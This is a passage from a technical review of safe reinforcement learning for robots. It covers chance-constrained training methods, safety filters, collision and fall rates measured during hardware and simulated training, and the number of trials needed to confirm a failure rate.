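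A filter also cannot respond to an obstacle the robot has not detected. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 50 cm to stop. If it first detects an obstacle 30 cm away, it will hit the obstacle at about 0.63 m/s. Lowering the risk level ε would not prevent this, because ε covers uncertainty about the robot's motion, not the limited range of its sensors.

Sometimes there is no allowed action left. For a robot between two walls, with the sideways drift from the earlier example, both conditions can hold only if:

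total free width ≥ 2·k(ε)·σ/α

With σ = 0.1 m/s, α = 1 and ε = 0.05 for each wall, the Gaussian version needs 33 cm of free width and the distribution-free version needs 87 cm. The corridor from the earlier example has 70 cm free, so only the Gaussian version fits. Doubling α would let both fit, but the robot would then have to brake twice as hard. Even a tiny margin can rule out every command. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) describes a state in which any margin does this, because the condition only just holds and the command has no immediate effect on it.

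When a filter finds no allowed action, Dhiman and colleagues suggest that a person take over or that the robot get more training data to reduce σ. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead let their filter exceed the limits with a penalty, so it always returned a command. They attribute the remaining 0.22% of violations in simulation to this choice. In the corridor simulations by Mestres and colleagues, filters that allowed fewer violations generally ran out of allowed actions at lower noise levels. The most tolerant filter in the comparison, from earlier work, kept finding actions until the sideways noise reached 25 cm per step, but it did not meet the required probability of safety.

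## Training a policy under a limit on collision probability

A filter corrects a policy's actions one at a time. Engineers can also build the limit into the training, so that the policy itself learns to stay safe. Most methods of this kind use an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average total of safety costs per episode:

E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c_t is the safety cost at step t and d is the limit. If c_t is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the left side is the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A chance constraint instead limits the share of episodes with any unsafe step. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy an expected-cost constraint while violating safety in every episode. With d = 1, for example, the constraint allows a robot to collide with something once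 per episode.

### Converting one limit into the other

Limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode to d = δ guarantees the chance constraint. This average is the sum of the risks at each step, and by the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than that sum. The limit allows an average risk of δ/(T + 1) over the T + 1 steps of an episode. With δ = 0.1 and 500 steps, that is 0.0002 per step.

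The union bound's double counting makes the conversion stricter than necessary. The table applies both constraints to three invented policies.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Unsafe steps in each of those episodes | Average unsafe steps per episode | Meets the chance constraint (δ = 0.1) | Meets the converted limit (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| B | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
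| C | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

Policy B violates the converted limit, while policy C satisfies it despite failing ten times as often. If failures typically last 20 steps, the conversion lowers a 10% limit on failed episodes to 0.5%. The two constraints are identical if every episode ends at its first unsafe step, as Recovery RL assumes. Ending the episode there suits collisions that stop the robot, but it prevents the robot from practising recovery from smaller violations, such as coming too close to a wall.

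*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) shows that the conversion reduces reward by at most λ̂·δ·T/(T + 1), where λ̂ measures how quickly the best achievable reward rises as the limit on the share of unsafe steps loosens. The loss is small for strict limits because δ is small, and at δ = 0 the constraints are equivalent. But λ̂ also depends on δ, and it is large for tasks in which safety is hard to achieve.

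### A price on violations

Many training methods handle a constraint by charging the policy for violations. *Lagrangian* methods adjust the price as training proceeds. The policy maximises its reward plus λ times its probability of staying safe, where λ is the price, and after each episode the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ − η·(S − (1 − δ)))

S is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast λ changes. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.01 and an unsafe one raises it by 0.09. λ therefore stays constant on average only when one episode in ten is unsafe.

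The multiplier λ tends to overshoot because the policy takes time to respond to it. Suppose λ = 1 would bring this robot's failure rate down to 10%, but the policy is slow to learn and fails in half of its first 100 episodes. By then λ has reached about 4. Even if the robot has no further failures, λ takes another 300 episodes to fall back to 1, and the policy is too cautious throughout. Once λ drops below 1, the policy takes too many risks again, and λ can rise only through new failures, which on a physical robot are collisions.

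Chen and colleagues prove that the average safety probability of all the policies produced in a long training run is at least 1 − δ. A run that alternated between policies with failure rates of 0% and 20% would meet this standard at δ = 0.1. The proof assumes that the algorithm almost fully re-optimises the policy before each change to the penalty weight, whereas the practical version updates the policy only once between changes.

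Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, treat the price as a control problem. In their description, a Lagrangian price is an *integral* controller, because it depends on the accumulated total of past violations. The older penalty method is a *proportional* controller, whose price depends only on the current violation. Their method, SPIL, combines them:

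λ = K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(accumulated excess)

The excess is the failure rate minus δ, and the engineer chooses the gains K_P and K_I. The proportional term reacts immediately and falls to zero when the policy meets its limit. The integral term then keeps a penalty on failures so that they do not return.

SPIL also limits the integral part with *integral separation*, a technique from industrial control that usually slows or stops accumulation while the error is large. In the example above, pausing accumulation whenever the excess was over 0.2 would have kept the first 100 episodes from adding to the total. The proportional part would still have discouraged violations during those episodes, but the penalty weight would not have stayed high afterward.

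An earlier version, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), tested SPIL on a task where one car follows another within a narrow range of distances. Learning was steadier than with the penalty and Lagrangian methods, and the policy performed better while staying safe. SPIL uses a model of the dynamics to calculate how the safety probability depends on the policy, so an inaccurate model could produce a misleading failure rate, and adjusting the weight on the safety constraint would not correct it.

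### Learning from whole episodes

To train on the chance constraint itself, an algorithm has to know how a small change to the policy affects the probability of a safe episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit formula for this gradient and used it in a navigation task:

∇Pr(safe episode) = E[G·Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

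Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy chooses action a_t in state s_t, and ∇log π is the change to the policy's parameters that makes that choice more likely. G is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm makes every action in a safe episode more likely and changes nothing after an unsafe one.

This formula needs no dynamics model, but learning with it is slow. If only 1% of episodes are safe early in training, 99 out of 100 provide no information about safety. Chen and colleagues (2023) replace G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, provided the episode has been safe so far. This estimate is a form of safety critic. The policy can then still learn from the earlier actions in an episode that fails at step 400. They prove that the new weights vary less than G, but the proof leaves out the ∇log π terms and so does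 not cover the whole gradient.

Chen and Paternain report that the direct gradient is so noisy in long episodes that it sometimes prevents the algorithm from solving the task. Counting unsafe steps gives a steadier signal but makes the problem stricter. They therefore count short windows of consecutive steps, and treat a window as safe only if every step in it is safe. One-step windows give the step count, and a window as long as the episode gives the chance constraint. In six simulated tasks with a rolling ball and a car, intermediate windows balanced reward and safety better than either extreme.

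Windows of intermediate length do not make the converted limit less strict. If policy B's 20 unsafe steps fall in the middle of an episode, they make 30 windows of 11 steps unsafe, so the average rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the limit stays at 0.1. Chen and Paternain's algorithm avoids this problem by adjusting the weight it gives to safety according to whether the whole episode was safe, and using the windows only in the reward from which the policy learns.

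### Mixing two actions

A policy under a chance constraint can sometimes do better by choosing at random. Suppose a robot can take a long route with no risk and a reward of 6, or a shortcut with a 20% risk of collision and a reward of 10. If the limit on collision probability is δ = 0.1, a robot that always makes the same choice has to take the long route. If it instead tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose the route, its overall risk is 10% and its average reward is 8.

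Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that under mild conditions an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two actions in any state. Imagine plotting every action as a point, with risk on one axis and reward on the other. Mixing two actions can reach any point on the line between them, and the best mixture at a given risk always lies on such a line. The policy chooses the two actions and the bias of the coin to solve:

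maximise w·Q(a₁) + (1 − w)·Q(a₂) subject to w·P(a₁) + (1 − w)·P(a₂) ≥ 1 − δ

Q is the expected reward after an action, P is the probability of staying safe, and w is the probability of choosing a₁. Mixing actions does not always help. A careful version of the shortcut, with a 10% risk and a reward of 9, would beat the coin toss if it were available. At δ = 0, a randomized policy never does better than the best policy without randomness.

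The same example shows why a Lagrange multiplier may never settle. With a multiplier of 20 on collision probability, the shortcut's penalized return is 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6, the same as the long route's. The better route switches from the shortcut to the long route as the multiplier rises past 20. No fixed multiplier makes the learner use each route half the time, so the multiplier keeps moving around 20 and the policy switches back and forth.

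To train a flipping policy, Shen and colleagues pick several risk levels at random and train one policy for each with an existing method. They then solve a small optimisation problem to choose two of these policies and how often to use each. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, this improved the results of existing algorithms under the same safety limits.

A robot's owner may still object to the coin toss. If the coin selects the shortcut, the robot sets off on a trip with a 20% risk of collision, twice the stated limit. The risk averages 10% over many trips, but the constraint doesn't limit the risk of an individual trip once the coin has been tossed.

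### Limiting each update of the policy

Lagrangian methods let the policy exceed its limit and then increase the penalty for doing so. RSGF-RL (robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning) instead checks each change to the policy before making it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to chance constraints and tests it on a humanoid and a drone.

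Let v be the policy's failure probability minus δ, so that the policy meets its limit when v ≤ 0. Let g be the gradient of v, which describes how v responds to changes in the policy's parameters, and let r be the change that would improve the reward fastest. The algorithm looks for the change ξ closest to r that keeps the policy safe:

minimise ‖ξ − r‖² subject to α·v + gᵀξ + (β/2)·‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The algorithm then adds h·ξ to the parameters, where h is the step size. The constraint works like a barrier function applied to learning. It lets the policy's risk increase more slowly the closer that risk is to the limit. The β term restricts large changes because the gradient is less reliable for them. If no change satisfies the constraint, the algorithm ignores the reward and uses ξ = −g/β, which reduces the risk.

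Suppose a policy has a single parameter, and increasing it by 1 adds 10 percentage points to the failure probability. The reward would improve fastest with ξ = 1. The table shows one update with δ = 0.1, α = 1, β = 0.2 and h = 0.5.

| Failure probability before | Chosen change ξ | Failure probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.52 | 4.6% |
| 6% | 0.31 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 12% | −0.28 | 10.6% |
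| 14% | −0.50 (no change satisfies the constraint) | 11.5% |

With exact values of v and g and a small enough step size, a policy that starts within its limit stays within it throughout training. A real algorithm has to estimate both from *rollouts*, which are trial runs of the current policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that after k updates with a constant step size:

v_k ≤ q·v_0 + (1 − q)·m, where q = (1 − αh)^k

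m = b + e + (b_g + e)²/(2α(β − L·h))

In these formulas, v_0 is the starting value, e is the sampling error, b and b_g are the systematic errors in the estimates of v and g, and L is the maximum rate of change of g. If the first policy is safe, later ones exceed the limit by at most m. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards m. An engineer who wants no excess can tighten the limit by m in advance.

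The bound holds for all of the first K updates with probability at least 1 − K·p, where p is the permitted probability of a bad estimate at each update. The number of rollouts per update, N, must satisfy:

N ≥ 2B²·ln(4/p)/e²

B is the largest possible value of a single rollout's estimate of v. With B = 1, estimating v to within 0.01 with 99% confidence for a single update requires about 120,000 rollouts. Keeping 99% confidence across 6,000 updates would require about 294,000 rollouts per update.

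These figures cover only v. The number of rollouts needed to estimate the gradient also grows with the number of parameters in the policy. One of the humanoid's networks has more than 160,000 parameters, so if each component of the gradient estimate could be as large as 1, limiting the error to 0.01 would take about 59 billion rollouts.

### RSGF-RL on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid with δ = 0.1 and for a small Crazyflie drone with δ = 0.05. The humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.4 m above the ground while squatting, and its body and head no higher than 0.2 m while crawling. When walking, it also had to stay upright and balanced over its feet. The drone had to stay at least 10 cm from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. Breaking any of these limits counts as a violation, so the drone can commit one without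 colliding with anything.

The researchers compared RSGF-RL with three established algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is widely used and has no safety constraint. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for violating a safety constraint. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) limits each update to a small region where an approximate constraint on expected cost holds. Each comparison used five training runs.

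| Task | Compared with | Violations with RSGF-RL | Task performance with RSGF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting | CPO | Fewer | Better |
| Squatting | PPO-Lagrangian | Fewer | Very similar |
| Squatting | PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty | Similar | Similar |
| Walking | PPO | Far fewer | Comparable by the end |
| Drone flight | PPO with safety penalties | Fewer | Comparable |

The violation curves for squatting and crawling also favoured RSGF-RL over plain PPO, which violated the height limits. On the drone task, PPO sacrificed safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The result for PPO with a well-chosen penalty shows that a fixed penalty can work as well as a more elaborate method. However, the right penalty varies from task to task, so finding it takes repeated training runs. These use only computing time in a simulator but would cause collisions on a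 real robot.

Training on the chance constraint itself tended to stall learning, possibly because a single pass or fail per episode gives too little information. The researchers replaced it with a summed cost based on the conversion to δ/(T + 1) unsafe steps, with an added term that rewards distance from the limit. They also discounted future costs by 0.99 per step. This worked better in practice, but the conversion then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most δ·κ, where κ is the average of 0.99⁻ᵏ over the steps k of an episode. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, κ is about 30 and the guaranteed limit is 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Training still took late violations into account, since the algorithm averaged future costs from states throughout each episode.

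The experiments did not meet the conditions of the safety bound either. Each update of the squatting policy used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, equivalent to about 200 full episodes. With 120,000 full rollouts per update, the training budget of 590 million steps would have allowed fewer than ten updates instead of about 6,000. The humanoid's α was also only 0.00002. At that setting, a gradient error of 0.01 alone adds at least 2.5 to m, and the bound allows 94% of any initial excess to remain after 6,000 updates.

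Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their step sizes also broke the theorem's conditions, that they have no tight limits on the systematic errors, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The low violation rates are evidence that the update rule works in these simulators, but they do not confirm that an engineer who sets δ = 0.1 will get a failure rate below 10%.

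Both robots then ran their policies without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the drone avoided oncoming obstacles. These demonstrations do not establish a failure rate on hardware. No violations during training put a real robot at risk.

### Certificates that cover many policies

Estimating a failure probability separately for every candidate policy takes a lot of data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) shows how to reuse the same data for all of them. Its constraint limits the probability that the robot's total safety cost exceeds a threshold.

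The method builds a table of failure probabilities, with an entry for each combination of state s, remaining budget b and time t. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′, b − cost, t + 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and a is the action the policy takes. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is below zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot has two steps left, each with an independent 10% chance of a bump that uses one unit of its budget. With one unit left, it fails only if it bumps twice, so q = 1%. With none left, any bump is a failure, so q = 19%. A good policy may therefore act differently in the same place depending on how much budget it has left.

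A learning robot does not know the transition probabilities P. Lu and Yi estimate them from samples, calculate a range of plausible values, and use the worst values in that range at every step. If the true probabilities lie within the range, no policy's true risk exceeds its value in the table, even if the policy was chosen after looking at the data. This avoids the problem of a planner submitting risky paths until one passes a test by luck.

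The number of samples grows in proportion to:

(number of states) × (number of actions) × [1/((1 − γ)³·r²) + 1/((1 − γ)·z²)]

Here γ is the discount factor, r is the acceptable loss of reward, and z is a safety margin. The loss is measured against the best policy whose failure probability is at least z below the limit. Halving z quadruples the second term. With γ = 0.99 and z = 0.01, that term is a million samples for each state and action, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

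This theoretical result is important but far from practical robot control. The method requires a short list of states and actions, but a robot that describes its situation with 25 numbers, each divided into ten ranges, would have 10²⁵ states. It also requires a solver that can find a good policy among those the table certifies, and that search may be very slow. The learner must be able to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it would need an accurate simulator. Lu and Yi tested the method on artificial problems and on the control of energy storage in a small model of a power grid.

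### Limiting the worst episodes

CVaR constraints limit the average cost of the worst episodes, and they can be used with neural networks. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle added 1 to the episode's cost, and coming closer than 0.4 m counted as a collision and ended the episode. They designed their method, VIA, to keep the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at or below 10. Like Lu and Yi's table, its policy depends on how much of a cost budget remains.

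After training, the researchers tested how the policy would react to small errors in its sensor readings. For every state the robot had visited, they calculated bounds on the commands the policy could give if each reading was off by up to 0.01. They then simulated each of nine commands within those bounds for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine led to a collision.

| Method | Limit during training | Success | Collisions | Average cost | States that passed |
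|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the fewest collisions, which He and colleagues attribute to its focus on the worst episodes. The table only partly supports this explanation. The other two CVaR methods collided more often than RCPO, which limits the average cost, so the details of the algorithm seem to matter at least as much as the type of constraint. The gap between VIA and RCPO is also small compared with the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points for both).

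Within VIA, narrowing the constraint to a smaller share of episodes reduced collisions. The collision rate was 12% when the constraint covered the worst 90% of episodes, 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst tenth. Because the cost limit stayed at 10, narrowing the constraint also made it stricter.

He and colleagues argue that their check reveals risks not reflected in average cost, since RCPO had the lowest cost but fewer of its states passed than VIA's. However, the check predicts collisions poorly. TD3, which had no safety constraint, passed more often than RCPO but collided nearly four times as often. Even in episodes that ended in a collision, 94.4% of VIA's states passed, because the check covers only one control interval. The bounds on the commands are rigorous, but He and colleagues say the collision test covers only a sample of those commands and does not prove that the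 moving robot is safe. The check also takes 2.5 seconds per state, which is too slow to run while the robot drives.

The researchers then ran the policy 500 times on a real Clearpath Jackal robot in a matching laboratory arena. The collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%, while the share of states that passed the check hardly changed, at 99.2%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate is about 6% to 11%.

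## Failure rates measured during training

The Jackal robot in the last section collided in 8% of its runs after it had finished learning. Studies of physical robots that are still learning report falls, crashes or human interventions, but few state a rate. The hourly rates below are the published counts divided by the training time.

### Legged robots

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a 7 kg four-legged robot, to walk forwards and backwards without prior simulation. On flat ground, two of the three training runs needed no human help. In the third, someone had to free the robot from a corner twice. Each run took about 1.5 hours, so there were two interventions in about 4.5 hours of training. An earlier system by Haarnoja and colleagues had needed more than a hundred interventions in a single run.

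The Minitaur probably fell much more often than it needed help, because it had a hand-designed controller for standing up again. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk with the same method, compared with over 100 times without a safety constraint. The constraint limited how far the body could tilt, and the algorithm adjusted the penalty for exceeding that limit during training. A fixed penalty with the best possible weight led to even fewer falls.

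Training took 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, and people had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times. Ha and colleagues attribute most of the increase in resets to the smaller training area, so the resets are a poor measure of how dangerous the surfaces were.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, directly counted falls as a four-legged robot practised difficult skills such as balancing on two legs. When the robot came close to falling, a recovery policy took over, and it returned control only once a simplified model of the robot predicted that the learning policy would stay out of danger for the next several steps. The robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, or at most 2.1 times per hour. If it fell four times, and falls were equally likely throughout, the true rate could still be as high as 4.8 per hour.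 In simulation, the robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with earlier safe learning methods.

Humanoids are harder to keep upright. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) simulated two humanoid models, training one robot at a time for 83 minutes of simulated experience to imitate training on hardware. The robots learned to walk after about 13 minutes and fell about 440 times per run. That is an average of about 320 falls per hour, but 99% of the falls across all successful runs came before the robot could walk. The rate was therefore roughly 2,000 falls per hour at first and 4 per hour afterwards.

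STRIDE penalizes falls but has no safety filter or recovery policy. Stiffer joint control and mirror-image copies of the training data sped up learning and together reduced falls by 81%. The researchers have not yet run the training on a physical humanoid. If each reset took 12 seconds, about as long as the Minitaur took to get up, 440 falls would add nearly an hour and a half to the 13 minutes of practice.

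*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) makes falls less damaging and easier to recover from. A second robot supports a small humanoid while it learns on hardware, detects its failures and resets it. The supporting robot can't carry a full-size humanoid, so the paper suggests using an industrial arm or an overhead crane for one that size.

### Drones and small cars

*Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017) describes the best-known case of deliberate crashing, in which a cheap drone flew into things 11,500 times. The drone took off and flew straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered an impact, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. It flew for over 40 hours at 20 indoor sites and collided about every 12 seconds. This was practical because the drone had a protective hull that was cheap to replace.

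A neural network learned to distinguish camera images from the start of each training flight, labelled safe, from those just before impact, labelled unsafe. The drone then steered towards whichever part of the view looked safest. At six test sites, two of which had also supplied training data, it flew for an average of 47 to 210 seconds before hitting something. People steering by the same camera image lasted 121 to 209 seconds. The drone outlasted them in a hallway, both empty and with chairs in it, but did worse at the other four sites. After 11,500 training crashes, its average flight times still corresponded to 17 to 77 collisions per hour.

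A fast car can't learn this way, because a crash at speed may end the training. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a tenth-scale car to drive off-road, starting with tight limits on its commands. The limits widened only as an ensemble of critics predicted with confidence that more aggressive commands were safe, and the policy maximised the average of its worst predicted outcomes. Failures during training fell by more than half, and the final policy was over 10% faster. High-speed failures almost disappeared, which probably matters more than the fall in the total, because those crashes do the most damage.

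| Robot | What was counted | Count | Time | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur, flat ground | Manual resets | 2 | 4.5 hours, three runs | 0.4 |
| Minitaur, mattress or doormats | Manual resets | 20–30 | 4.5–5.5 hours | about 4–7 |
| Four-legged robot with recovery policy | Falls | fewer than 5 | 115 minutes | at most 2.1 |
| Drone | Deliberate collisions | 11,500 | over 40 hours | about 290 |
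| Humanoid, simulated | Falls | about 440 | 83 minutes | about 320 |

The failure rates in these rows can't be used to rank the robots by safety, because the Minitaur's rate leaves out every fall it recovered from by itself, and the four-legged robot began with a working recovery policy while the humanoid began with nothing.

### Human interventions on robot arms

In many recent hardware experiments, a person watches a robot arm train, ready to take over with a hand controller. The usual measure is the share of steps during which the person is in control. *Res-HIL* (2026) trained an arm to insert a peg into a hole, using steps of equal length, so the share of steps was also the share of time under human control. This share was generally lower than with HIL-SERL, a widely used earlier method, although the harder version of the task needed human help for longer. In *How to Learn from What a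 Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the share fell to nearly zero on all five tasks during training.

*UniIntervene* (2026) reduced human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real UR7e arm, and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. Its software decides when to intervene, which is part of the job a person would otherwise do, so the arm may have needed correction more often than people intervened.

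An intervention rate can't be read as a collision rate, because a person may step in to prevent a crash or only to speed up a slow attempt. When the rate is measured as a share of time, one 50-second rescue gives the same figure as ten 5-second nudges. The number of interventions also depends on the operator's habits. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well training converged. Under its guidelines, the operator lets the robot continue after a first severe error and intervenes early only when the same error happens again. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task. A more nervous operator would record more interventions with the same robot, so one person supervised all the training.

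### Benchmarks that count violations during training

Most benchmarks score the finished policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also measured the *cost rate*, the sum of all safety costs during training divided by the number of steps. They trained five algorithms for 10 million steps on each of three standard simulated tasks and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the safety cost per 100 training steps.

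| Algorithm | Staying inside a boundary | Reaching goals among hazards | Hopping under a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| WCSAC | 18 | 16 | 19 |
| SAC with a barrier penalty | 24 | 6 | 73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 33 | 6 | 72 |

CPO had the lowest rate on every task; the next best algorithm's rate was 1.4 to 5 times as high. But if the rate counts each unsafe step once, CPO still took between 100,000 and 1.2 million unsafe steps per run, more collisions than any physical robot would survive.

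A low cost rate can also mean that the robot hardly learned anything. Among the hazards, CPO's final return was about zero while the two SAC algorithms reached about 26, and none of the five algorithms met the safety limit at the end. *SafeExplorer* avoids rewarding such failures by counting the falls before the average reward passes a set threshold and stays above it, so a robot that never learns gets no score. The average number of falls covers only successful training runs, so the number of successes has to be reported with it.

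The cost rate doesn't distinguish brief violations from long ones either. Eckel and colleagues also recorded the longest run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode, and averaged the worst 10% of cases. In the hardest version of a navigation task they designed, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training the longest violations covered 20% of an episode with CPO and 50% with WCSAC. In a 50-step episode, that is 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row. However, a policy can also score well on this measure if it has stopped exploring and takes the same short cut through the unsafe area every time.

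The training results favour methods that correct actions before the robot carries them out. The predictive filter on a simulated drone removed over 99% of unsafe training steps. Methods that penalise violations or include risk in the policy's objective more often cut failures by about half, as with the Minitaur and the small car. But the studies used different tasks and comparison methods, and the filter needed a model of the drone's dynamics, while the methods used on the other two robots did not need a dynamics model.

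### Letting the robot crash in a simulator

The common alternative is to train in simulation, where collisions damage no hardware, and to put only the finished policy on the robot. Engineers can then treat collisions as useful data. Normally a simulated episode ends at the first collision and the robot restarts somewhere else, so it spends little time in the narrow places where it most needs training.

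*SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot by often restarting it shortly before a crash. The simulator stores the last 2 seconds of the robot's motion. When a collision ends an episode, the next one has an 80% chance of starting from a stored state about 2 seconds before impact, with the same position and speed. Only 10% of collisions end an episode early in training, so that the robot can first learn to reach its goal, and this share rises to 50% as the robot improves. Training took about an hour on one graphics card, with 2,048 simulated robots running in parallel, and produced the equivalent of 46 days of experience for a single robot.

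The researchers tested each version in 300 trials in densely cluttered rooms.

| Version | Trials with a collision | Trials that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Without restarts before crashes | 8.0% | 83.0% |
| Without the built-in safety filter | 11.7% | 74.3% |
| Without the penalty on abrupt or excessive commands | 18.0% | 57.0% |

Three earlier methods collided in 14% to 22% of trials. The restarts clearly helped the robot reach its goal, but the difference between collision rates of 5% and 8% could be due to chance. The filter and the penalty on commands reduced collisions more than the restarts did.

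In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the robot where it is after a collision and let it try again. The episode ends only after K collisions, although each one still counts as a failure in the training data. With K = 2, the success rate in an unfamiliar test area was 80%, compared with 74% when every collision ended the episode. The robot also needed at least 36.7% fewer training steps to reach success rates of 50%, 70% and 80%.

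With K = 50, the success rate stayed below that of the ordinary method throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle tends to hit it repeatedly in the same way, which fills the data with near-identical collisions. Discarding a collision when the robot's heading had changed by less than 3° made the choice of K matter less. With this rule, a training run of about 50,000 steps included 5,587 collisions at K = 50 and 231 at K = 2, and even 231 would be hard to justify on a physical robot.

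Training with lightly penalised collisions can also teach a robot to leave too little room around obstacles. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars it could not sense. In early trials, collisions ended the episode and the arm never learned to avoid the pillars, so Hao let it pass through them for a small penalty. The reward was the same for a near miss as for a wide berth, and the arm learned to pass within 1 cm of the pillars. It collided in 6.5% of episodes at the training radius of 3 cm, in 30% when the pillars were half a centimetre thicker, and in 90% at a radius of 5.5 cm.

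Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 or 50 did not reliably fix this, but adding a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar did. The arm then kept nearly 5 cm away, and its collision rate stayed below 6% at every radius, though its path was about 19% longer. A planner with an explicit safety margin would have had this clearance from the start, while a policy trained on collisions has it only if the reward includes a term for clearance.

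### What remains when the policy moves to hardware

Chen and colleagues varied friction, mass and sensor delay during training to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and reality. They then tested it on a real Unitree Go2 without further training and compared it with earlier learned methods and the robot's built-in navigation, which follows a premade map. The table shows how many of the ten trials on each course included a collision.

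| Course | SEA-Nav | ABS | REASAN | Built-in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered room | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Obstacle course | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Winding track | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On hardware, SEA-Nav collided in 5 of 40 trials (12.5%), compared with at most 5% in simulation. The 95% confidence interval for the hardware rate runs from about 4% to 27%, and the courses were different, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The built-in navigation collided in 4 of 40 trials, so the learned policy was no safer overall. Much of its advantage was speed, as it averaged 1.2 to 1.6 m/s instead of 0.3 to 0.5 m/s.

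The Jackal's 500 runs measured the same problem more precisely. The robot collided almost five times as often on hardware as in simulation, even in a matching arena. Wang and colleagues also ran their policy on three real robots, which reached their goals where the ordinary policy collided or got stuck, but these were demonstrations and provided no collision rate for comparison.

### How many trials support a claim

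A run of trials without a collision doesn't prove that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an engineer needs enough trials to make this probability at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

This formula gives the 59 simulations that a planner needed at δ = 0.05. More trials are needed if some end in a collision.

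| Limit to confirm | Trials needed with no collisions | With one collision | With two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

At one minute per trial, confirming a 1% failure rate takes 5 hours, and confirming a 0.01% rate takes three weeks of continuous operation. The engineer also has to set the number of trials beforehand, because one who keeps adding trials until the results look good enough will approve an unsafe robot too often.

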